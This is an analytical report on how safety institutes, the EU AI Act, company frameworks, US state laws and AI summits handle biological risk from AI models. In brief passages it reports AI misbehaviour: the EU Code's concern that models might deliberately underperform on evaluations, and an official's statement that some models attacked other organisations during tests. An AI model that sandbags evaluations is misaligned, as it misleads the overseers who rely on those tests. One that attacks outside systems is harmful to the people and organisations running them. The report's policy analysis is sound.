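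The institutes got different results from the same model and the same questions. Their mathematics scores differed by more than five percentage points, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced to limits on the length of answers and to the way each team's software read them. After the teams corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. Reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 out of 100 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the team had spent more time on its instructions to the model for this test.

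Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the Network published in February 2025. It examined whether tests give the same results in different languages. Members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, using questions about privacy, crime and intellectual property as well as attempts to get around safeguards. They also tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as further participants.

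The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) mentions chemical and biological capabilities as a field in which tests must work across languages, but the exercise it reports did not test them. In that exercise, the automated marks at first looked similar across languages. Human reviewers then found mistakes in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

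The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. According to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The published results don't name the models. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), covers these subjects in nine languages but has no section on biology.

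The agents behaved less safely than chatbots had in the earlier exercise. Neither of the two agents passed more than about 57% of the tests on fraud and leaks in any language, although the tests were few and not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The institutes used AI models as judges, and the models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time and were usually more lenient.

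In cybersecurity, the institutes varied the settings to see which affected the results. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. However, the agents ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, found no later joint exercise.

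Some of these lessons still apply to biology. If settings alone can move a score by five or ten points, two institutes may report different biology scores for the same model only because their settings differ. AISI uses AI to grade many of the answers in its biology tests. The error rates in the third exercise are a reason to check such graders against people, though those rates come from a different kind of task. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English might be weaker in another language. The Network has the speakers to test this but has published no such test for biology.

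### What the shared guidance covers

The Network completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It does not mention biology or CBRN, and its example of a misuse risk is a cyber risk.

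The document covers tests that software can mark, such as multiple-choice questions and longer answers graded by another AI model. It leaves out most of the methods that matter for biological risk: attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need an expert's judgement, and human uplift studies. It refers readers to guidance from RAND for uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, so it doesn't help readers decide what score should cause alarm.

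Some of its advice would still improve a written biology exam. It advises evaluators to keep some questions or answers private, record whether a model's safeguards were on or off, and check a sample of the AI grader's marks against human judgement. Evaluators who adjust their instructions to improve a model's performance should do so on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise they may measure how well they have tuned the instructions to those particular questions.

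Future guidance could be more useful for biology. The Network says it may address the missing methods in later publications, and AISI says the next ones will pay particular attention to agents. Guidance on agents would be relevant to models that operate biological tools, even if it didn't mention biology.

### What the other institutes say about biological risk

Of the Network's members outside Britain, the United States and the EU, Canada has the clearest public position. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but should not publish sensitive test questions on CBRN. The post does not report that the institute has run any CBRN tests itself.

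The Canadian post belongs to a series by Network members. Singapore's post covers testing whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, and France's covers what to test first when money and time are short. Both subjects matter for biological testing, but AISI does not mention biology in its summary of either post.

In the table, "none found" means no public statement on biological risk turned up. An institute with this entry may still do confidential work on the subject, or leave it to another part of its government.

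| Country | Public position on biological risk | Part in the Network's work |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Sensitive CBRN test questions should go only to vetted recipients who need them | Translated tasks and analysed results for the test of agents |
| Japan | Co-led the 2025 exercise whose report calls for robust tests of biological capabilities; no position of its own found | Co-led the language exercise |
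| Singapore | The same as Japan | Helped to lead all three exercises |
| Australia | None found | Ran cybersecurity tests on agents; contributed to the best practice document |
| France | None found | Supplied a cybersecurity test and new tasks for agents |
| South Korea | None found | Translated and checked tasks |
| Kenya | None found | Supplied and translated tasks for agents |
| India | None found | Not a member |

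India announced its institute in January 2025, with a focus on Indian data and the country's social and linguistic diversity. It is the only institute in the table that is not in the Network.

This thin record isn't necessarily a failure, because ten governments don't each need a team of virologists to test the same few models. A small institute may do more good by testing how models handle fraud in its own languages. But most members depend on what the UK and US choose to tell them about biology, and have little means of checking it.

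### Why biological tests are hard to share

Secrecy is part of the difficulty because some biological testing relies on classified knowledge. Only four of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. Tests that draw on classified material could therefore probably be shared with only some members.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that a leaked test could work as a weapons manual, because a realistic test may need detailed questions and answers about how to make them. It suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with some invented examples, but give the questions only to vetted recipients. It includes governments and evaluation networks among the groups that could receive sensitive material under controls. On this view, the Network could share biological tests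 among its members if it could do so securely.

Companies have made a similar proposal in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which would sort the results of biological tests into those that are public, those shared with trusted experts and those kept private. Information would reach a wider audience only if there was high confidence that sharing it would not spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to it. This is a sensible default, but outsiders would be unable to check some of the most important findings, and the companies behind the proposal have a commercial interest in keeping bad results private.

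Confidential access to models is a further obstacle. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*, proposes asking whether a piece of information might belong to a company and whether a leak could advance dangerous capabilities or harm national security. Institutes could freely share standards for evaluation, testing software and lessons about how to run an institute. They would need to decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, because the techniques that reveal a dangerous ability could also help someone use it. Test results shared after a model's release also need case-by-case decisions.

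Thurnherr would keep pre-release results and access to unreleased models from the Network, though an institute might share them with a single trusted ally. Developers in Britain and the United States give the institutes access voluntarily, and they might stop if their secrets reached ten governments. This argument is strong for unreleased models but much weaker once a model is on sale, and Thurnherr accepts that the framework would have to change if the institutes gained the power to demand information.

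None of this fully explains why the Network has done nothing on biology in public. It can test open-weight models without a developer's permission, and it used them in all three exercises. Its members could give such a model harmless questions about ordinary laboratory work and compare how each institute scores the answers. ReproBAIT, in which AISI and SecureBio asked coding agents to rebuild biological tools, shows that researchers can publish a biological evaluation that names the models and gives their scores. A joint exercise using harmless questions would show whether the institutes' biology scores are comparable, though not how dangerous any model is.

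Countries do the more sensitive work in pairs. The Logic reported in 2024 that the UK and US had signed a deal to share information and develop evaluations together. They jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 later that year. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) reports that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude and gave their findings to Anthropic, but that only the US results on biology became public.

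Other partnerships deal with different subjects. According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Canada and Britain agreed in July 2025 to put $1 million into research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Britain may still pass on biological findings in private, since AISI shares its Chem-Bio team's results with allied governments. The EU differs from the other members because its AI Office has legal powers over developers.

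### What China says about biological weapons knowledge

China's main policy document on AI risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, includes the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Chinese cybersecurity bodies published it in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to the framework, AI models learn from very broad data, including the basic science behind such weapons. It says extremists or terrorists could therefore use a model, together with software that looks up further documents, to gain the ability to design and make them. The framework warns that this could undermine existing weapons controls.

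That is close to the British and American concern about general-purpose models. The first version of the framework, from 2024, also advised developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training. Both versions are guidance for companies and standards writers, not law, and they set no penalty for a developer whose model fails a biological test.

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The main job of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025, is to represent the country in discussions with foreign institutes. It is a coalition whose members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several state-backed research bodies. Its members and other Chinese groups do the testing, so a foreign institute that wanted to compare biological results would have to deal with a laboratory as well as the association.

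Some of these groups have tested models for biological risk. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published a technical report on Chinese and foreign models. It sorted risks into three zones: green for ordinary use with monitoring, yellow for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for suspending development or release. No model reached the red zone in any field. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models, and said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study.

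The finding is cautious and concerns models that are now more than a year old. It does show that Chinese researchers ask much the same questions as their British and American colleagues and are willing to publish an uncomfortable answer. But there is no test that both sides have run in the same way. AISI's ReproBAIT study included two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. A British institute can therefore already examine Chinese models without any agreement between governments, but it can't as easily ask the developers to fix a weakness.

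### Talks between China and the West

Scientists have agreed on more about biological risks from AI than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western researchers, proposed several red lines for AI development in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The group issued another statement in London in April 2026. Its statements have influence because some of the field's best-known scientists take part, but the participants do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything.

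After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States also announced an official channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". It is unclear whether biology is on the agenda or has come up in any exchange since. An outbreak or attempted attack that involved AI might count as an incident, but that is also unclear.

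In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that the two countries should put these risks on their agenda. Open-weight models cross borders freely, so neither government can protect itself by controlling only its own companies, and neither gains if a terrorist uses one. Goldsmith wants the United States to monitor open-source communities for signs of dangerous work and to remain willing to exchange intelligence with China. He also wants common standards for screening the private development of harmful agents.

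China and the United States share an interest here, but sharing intelligence would be a hard place to start. The Network's members are mostly allies, and even they have not published a joint biological test. China and the United States would also have to worry that details of a test, or of a weakness in a model, might help the other's military. Common standards for screening look more realistic because they reveal little about either country's models or weapons research. An agreement on what to report after a serious incident would be similarly modest, and the two countries could use the new channel for such reports without sharing test questions.

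## What must AI developers do about biological risk, by law and by their own promises?

The British and American AI institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand information, test a model, fine its developer and order the model off the EU market. There is no public sign that it has used any of these powers over a biological risk. Some American states also have laws, and those in California and New York mainly require companies to disclose how they manage the risk. Much still depends on the companies' own safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

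### Which models the EU's rules cover

The EU's AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model basic duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use them. Such risks include harm to public health or public security.

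A model falls into this group if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the law firm Steptoe. In July 2025 that threshold covered all the leading models, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted.

The amount of computing is easy to measure but a crude guide to biological risk. A smaller model trained on a lot of specialist data could be more capable in virology than a larger one. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. But to decide whether a model is general-purpose, the AI Office checks whether it can produce language, or turn text into images or video, so many biological AI tools may fall outside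 these rules altogether.

Article 55 of the Act sets out the stricter duties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must evaluate the model, including by organised attempts to find its weaknesses, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyber-attack. Article 55 doesn't mention biology, but one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages at the front) does.

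Developers of open-weight models have the same duties if their models pose systemic risk. The Act excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### How the Code of Practice treats biology

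The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Georgetown University's CSET considered the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Under *Article 55* of the Act, a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

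A signatory must first identify the risks. Every signatory must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, along with loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks, so it covers both biosafety and biosecurity. It also covers the two usual worries about misuse, that AI could let less skilled people succeed and that it could let skilled people do more harm. The signatory must also write scenarios of how the harm could occur.

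The next step is analysis, in which the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model with the best available methods, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code's examples of suitable methods include question sets, attempts to break the safeguards, human uplift studies and substitute tests for classified material. Testers need relevant expertise and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

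The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations, which is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the Code leaves that judgment mostly to the company. For CBRN, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so that the company decides in advance what it would do next. The company must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. Because each company writes its own tiers, two companies could get the same test result, reach opposite conclusions and both comply, as long as each could justify its tiers.

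If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold the model back, restrict it or recall it. Possible safeguards include filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and giving only vetted users access. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. The signatories also recognise that they should look for ways to reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for medicine.

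Companies must also protect a model from theft, because a thief could remove its safeguards. They must plan for outside attackers about as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense in general, although a model that is weaker overall might still be better at biology.

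### What a developer must tell the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework without redactions, and then a report on each model by the time it goes on sale. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test. The AI Office can ask for more. It can also let a company acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late, if the company promptly sends its reasons for proceeding. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

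A company may redact the report only where national-security law requires it. This exception matters more for biology than for most subjects because some American tests use classified information, so the AI Office might not see some of the findings it most needs. The public sees even less, because companies need only publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has 10 days to make a first report if it knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to someone's death, and 15 days for serious harm to health. Both periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which in an outbreak could be long after the first cases. Investigators may need months to find the source, and may never learn whether anyone used an AI model.

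The rules also cover near misses poorly. If a company finds that a user got dangerous advice but has no evidence that the user acted on it, the case would probably not count as a serious incident, because no harm followed. The company might have to update its report on the model, but only if the case undermined its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. Such cases do occur. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models in 2026 and banned the accounts.

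### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office can take four kinds of formal action, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can demand documents and information (Article 91). It can evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92). It can order a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). A company also risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer or refuses access.

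The European Commission calls its regular technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Before issuing an order under Article 93, the AI Office would normally hold a more structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thought it was hard to predict how the AI Office would use its powers, and noted that other European bodies wanted strong enforcement.

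The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data.

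The Commission did not at first name the companies. In an October interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked other organisations during tests, and several Chinese companies. She said that the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity, and described the use of AI to develop biological weapons as a more serious risk for the future.

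The EU's actions reflect this order of priorities. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September and is testing both. There has been no similar announcement about biology. The AI Office has prepared for such work, since SecureBio and its partners have a contract to supply it with biological evaluations. Answers to the August questions about outside evaluations and monitoring could also have included biological results, because the same duties apply to every systemic risk. But the Commission has published no finding, order or fine concerning biological risk.

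The Act's scientific panel could prompt a case about biological risk. Its 60 independent AI experts advise the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a smaller model belongs in the systemic-risk group, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The panel is new, and no alert about biology has become public. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, at what the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes as its second regular meeting. Because its members are experts in AI, the panel may need outside advice on virology.

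### What companies promised at Seoul

Before the EU's duties applied, developers made similar promises that were not legally binding. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

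The commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and named no body to check them. They led more companies to publish frameworks, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with one in 2025. But some signatories had not published one. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compared leading companies' frameworks with the EU's Code. It listed documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

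### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw the line

The three companies' lower biological thresholds all describe a model that could give serious help to non-specialists or people with limited resources. The table uses the frameworks in force in late 2025 and shows the first model to trigger each company's precautions, since later models are more capable.

| Developer | Lower biological threshold | What it triggers | First model affected |
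|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for people with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong safeguards against misuse and theft before release | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use CBRN weapons | Its third safety level, with stricter controls on use and stronger protection against theft | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
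| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that could add harm on a severe scale | Stronger security, and a review of the safeguards before release | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025, at an early-warning level below the threshold |

The companies measure "help" differently. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were common. This stops the threshold from rising as people get used to AI. A company that compared each model only with its competitors' latest models could find almost no added risk each time, while the total risk kept growing.

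OpenAI and Anthropic also have higher thresholds. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human involvement. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Google's 2025 framework had only one CBRN threshold. No company appears to have announced that a model has reached one of the higher biological levels.

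In each of the three cases in the table, the company acted as a precaution. OpenAI and Anthropic said they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, but they did not claim to have proved it. If anything, they acted early, since the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 4, found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so its result doesn't make the precaution a mistake. The companies' early action is some evidence against the suspicion that companies will always judge their own models leniently.

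The larger problem is that a company can change its promise. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that pausing on its own would not make the world safer if less careful developers continued. That could be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul, which had no exception for what competitors do.

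The EU's Code slightly limits developers' freedom to change their frameworks. A signatory that changes its framework must explain how and why in a log, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The framework must also remain at least as good as the best current practice. The AI Office could object to a weaker biological threshold on that basis, although there is no public case of it doing so.

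### What American states require

California was the first state to turn parts of these frameworks into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessment and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office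 of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The definition excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. This is reasonable, since a developer shouldn't have to answer for the contents of a textbook. But Zhang and colleagues suspected that novices in their study benefited partly from finding the right source. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover this kind of help, even if the user would never have found the source alone.

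New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its computing and revenue thresholds are the same as California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. An Illinois measure, SB 315, also names biological harm in its definition of catastrophic risk.

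### Who checks a developer's biological assessment?

The first outside check in the EU comes from evaluators the developer appoints. The Code requires them to be independent of the company, including financially, and to have expertise in the risk. A company can do without them if its new model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. It can also do without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. This second exception could matter in biology, where few organisations have the right skills and security.

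The AI Office has started to work on the quality of these checks. It held a workshop on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*. If an outside evaluator finds a serious problem, the company normally can't delay publication of the finding for more than 30 business days, unless publishing it would increase the risk. That exception might apply quite often in biology.

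The second check is the AI Office, which reads the reports and can test the model. It is doubtful that the office has enough people to do this well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. The office can hire outside specialists, but it needs some expertise of its own to tell a good biological evaluation from a poor one.

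In the EU, a company that wrongly judges its model safe would have to redo the assessment and update its report. The AI Office could demand information, test the model and order further safeguards or a recall. A fine would be less certain, because the Act punishes companies for failing in their duties, and an honest mistake after careful testing might not count as a failure. California's law is weaker on this point. A developer can face a penalty for not following its own framework or for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not for a statement made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

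Writing about the voluntary accord between AI companies and President Trump, Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues that companies still largely decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He wants specific warning signs, each with an agreed response. For example, evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that once needed an expert would lead to independent testing before release. The companies' frameworks already pair thresholds with responses, but those responses bind only the company, and governments have no agreed response.

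European officials deny that their rules are weak. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September that the AI Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. Virkkunen argued that the EU had enough tools, and that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Developers respond that they have applied stricter safeguards before anyone proved a danger, and that rules for one company achieve little if its competitors ignore them.

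Both replies are partly right. The EU's system is oversight in the full legal sense, because a public body can examine a developer's biological assessment and overrule it. But nobody outside the Commission can yet tell how closely it examines these assessments. When OpenAI reported an incident involving its agents in September, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, according to Cornelißen, so the public could not judge whether it was on time. California's law is better described as compulsory disclosure, which helps outsiders notice a bad assessment but doesn't make any official responsible for correcting it.

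Even the AI Office's power to recall a model would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so the assessment of such models has to be right before release.

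## Do the AI summits, the OECD and the United Nations' AI bodies deal with biology?

Governments also discuss the risks of AI at summits and in international organisations that have many more members than the Network. At the first two AI summits, in 2023 and 2024, they named biology as a serious concern, but they left it out of the 2025 and 2026 declarations. The most thorough work on biology to come from the summits is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that makes no policy recommendations. None of these bodies can demand a model for testing or delay its release.

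### Biology in the summit declarations

The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration with the European Union on the risks of the most capable AI. They wrote in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology".

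The declaration mentions biology only briefly, but it covers a wide range of risks. It includes serious harm that is "either deliberate or unintentional", so accidents count as well as attacks. It also includes specialised AI whose harmful abilities match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That could cover a powerful biological AI tool, which might fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But the governments promised little beyond building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies, which could differ between countries.

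Ministers were more specific at the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds in their safety frameworks. The ministers also affirmed the importance of the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors.

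Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU endorsed the Seoul statement, the summit text that deals most directly with biological weapons. China had joined the earlier Bletchley declaration but is not listed among them.

The ministers at Seoul also planned to work with companies and scientists to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* mentions biological and chemical weapons in its first point about this work. Common thresholds would have been useful because each company still sets its own, under both the EU's Code of Practice and the commitments companies made at Seoul.

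The third summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, produced the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which does not mention biology or weapons. Its priorities include wider access to AI, jobs and energy use. On safety, the participants praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep working on risks to "information integrity", meaning the spread of false or misleading content.

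A footnote limits the Paris statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of earlier summits too. The limit doesn't explain why the statement omits biology. If it also applied at Seoul, it didn't stop ministers there from discussing biological weapons. The topic reasonably fits within the limit, because a terrorist who gets help from a commercial chatbot is misusing a civil product.

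China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, as Business Standard (2025) reported. These two countries have the most experience of testing models for biological risk. The British government complained that the text did not deal well enough with national security.

The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. The list of endorsers published with the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts differ slightly. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

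The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention biology either. The participants noted that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" remained important, and they recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". They wanted more countries to have the infrastructure for AI research, but didn't mention the misuse of that research. They also recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests, tools and good practice. Evaluators could use it to share tests built on harmless laboratory questions, but not tests built on sensitive ones.

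The change may be partly because a text acceptable to nearly ninety governments has to be vaguer than one for 28. That can't be the whole explanation, since the United States and China both accepted a reference to biotechnology in 2023. France and India, which hosted later summits, also put more weight than earlier hosts had on access to AI and its economic benefits, which matter more to many of the countries that joined later.

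This has limited significance, because summit declarations are not binding and the British and American institutes kept testing models for biological risk after the summits stopped mentioning it. The main loss is the shared plan governments had at Seoul to agree on what counts as a severe risk, which neither of the later declarations takes up.

### What is planned for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out these aims.

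Biology is not among Switzerland's announced priorities for the 2027 summit, though it would fit under safe use. Switzerland also wants to set up stable processes for international dialogue. These could help with biological risk, which needs work between summits more than another declaration. *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (Swissinfo, 2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. A plan made in Geneva would therefore have to continue under a new host, and it is unclear whether the Seoul plan did so after its first change of host.

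### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also started the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and a shorter update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), followed that October. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition, came out in February 2026.

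More than 30 people write the report, and specialists comment on early drafts of the chapters. A full draft then goes to a group of senior scientists, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. AISI in Britain and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

The writers decide what to do with the comments, so governments can object to a passage but can't remove it. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. This independence is useful for biology because a government might prefer to keep an awkward finding quiet, but it also means that no government has to accept the conclusions. The published list of those that nominated panel members includes China, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but not the United States.

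Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. It makes sense to include them because they know more than anyone about their own tests, but they also have an interest in how the report describes their models. The writers control the text, which gives some protection against company influence.

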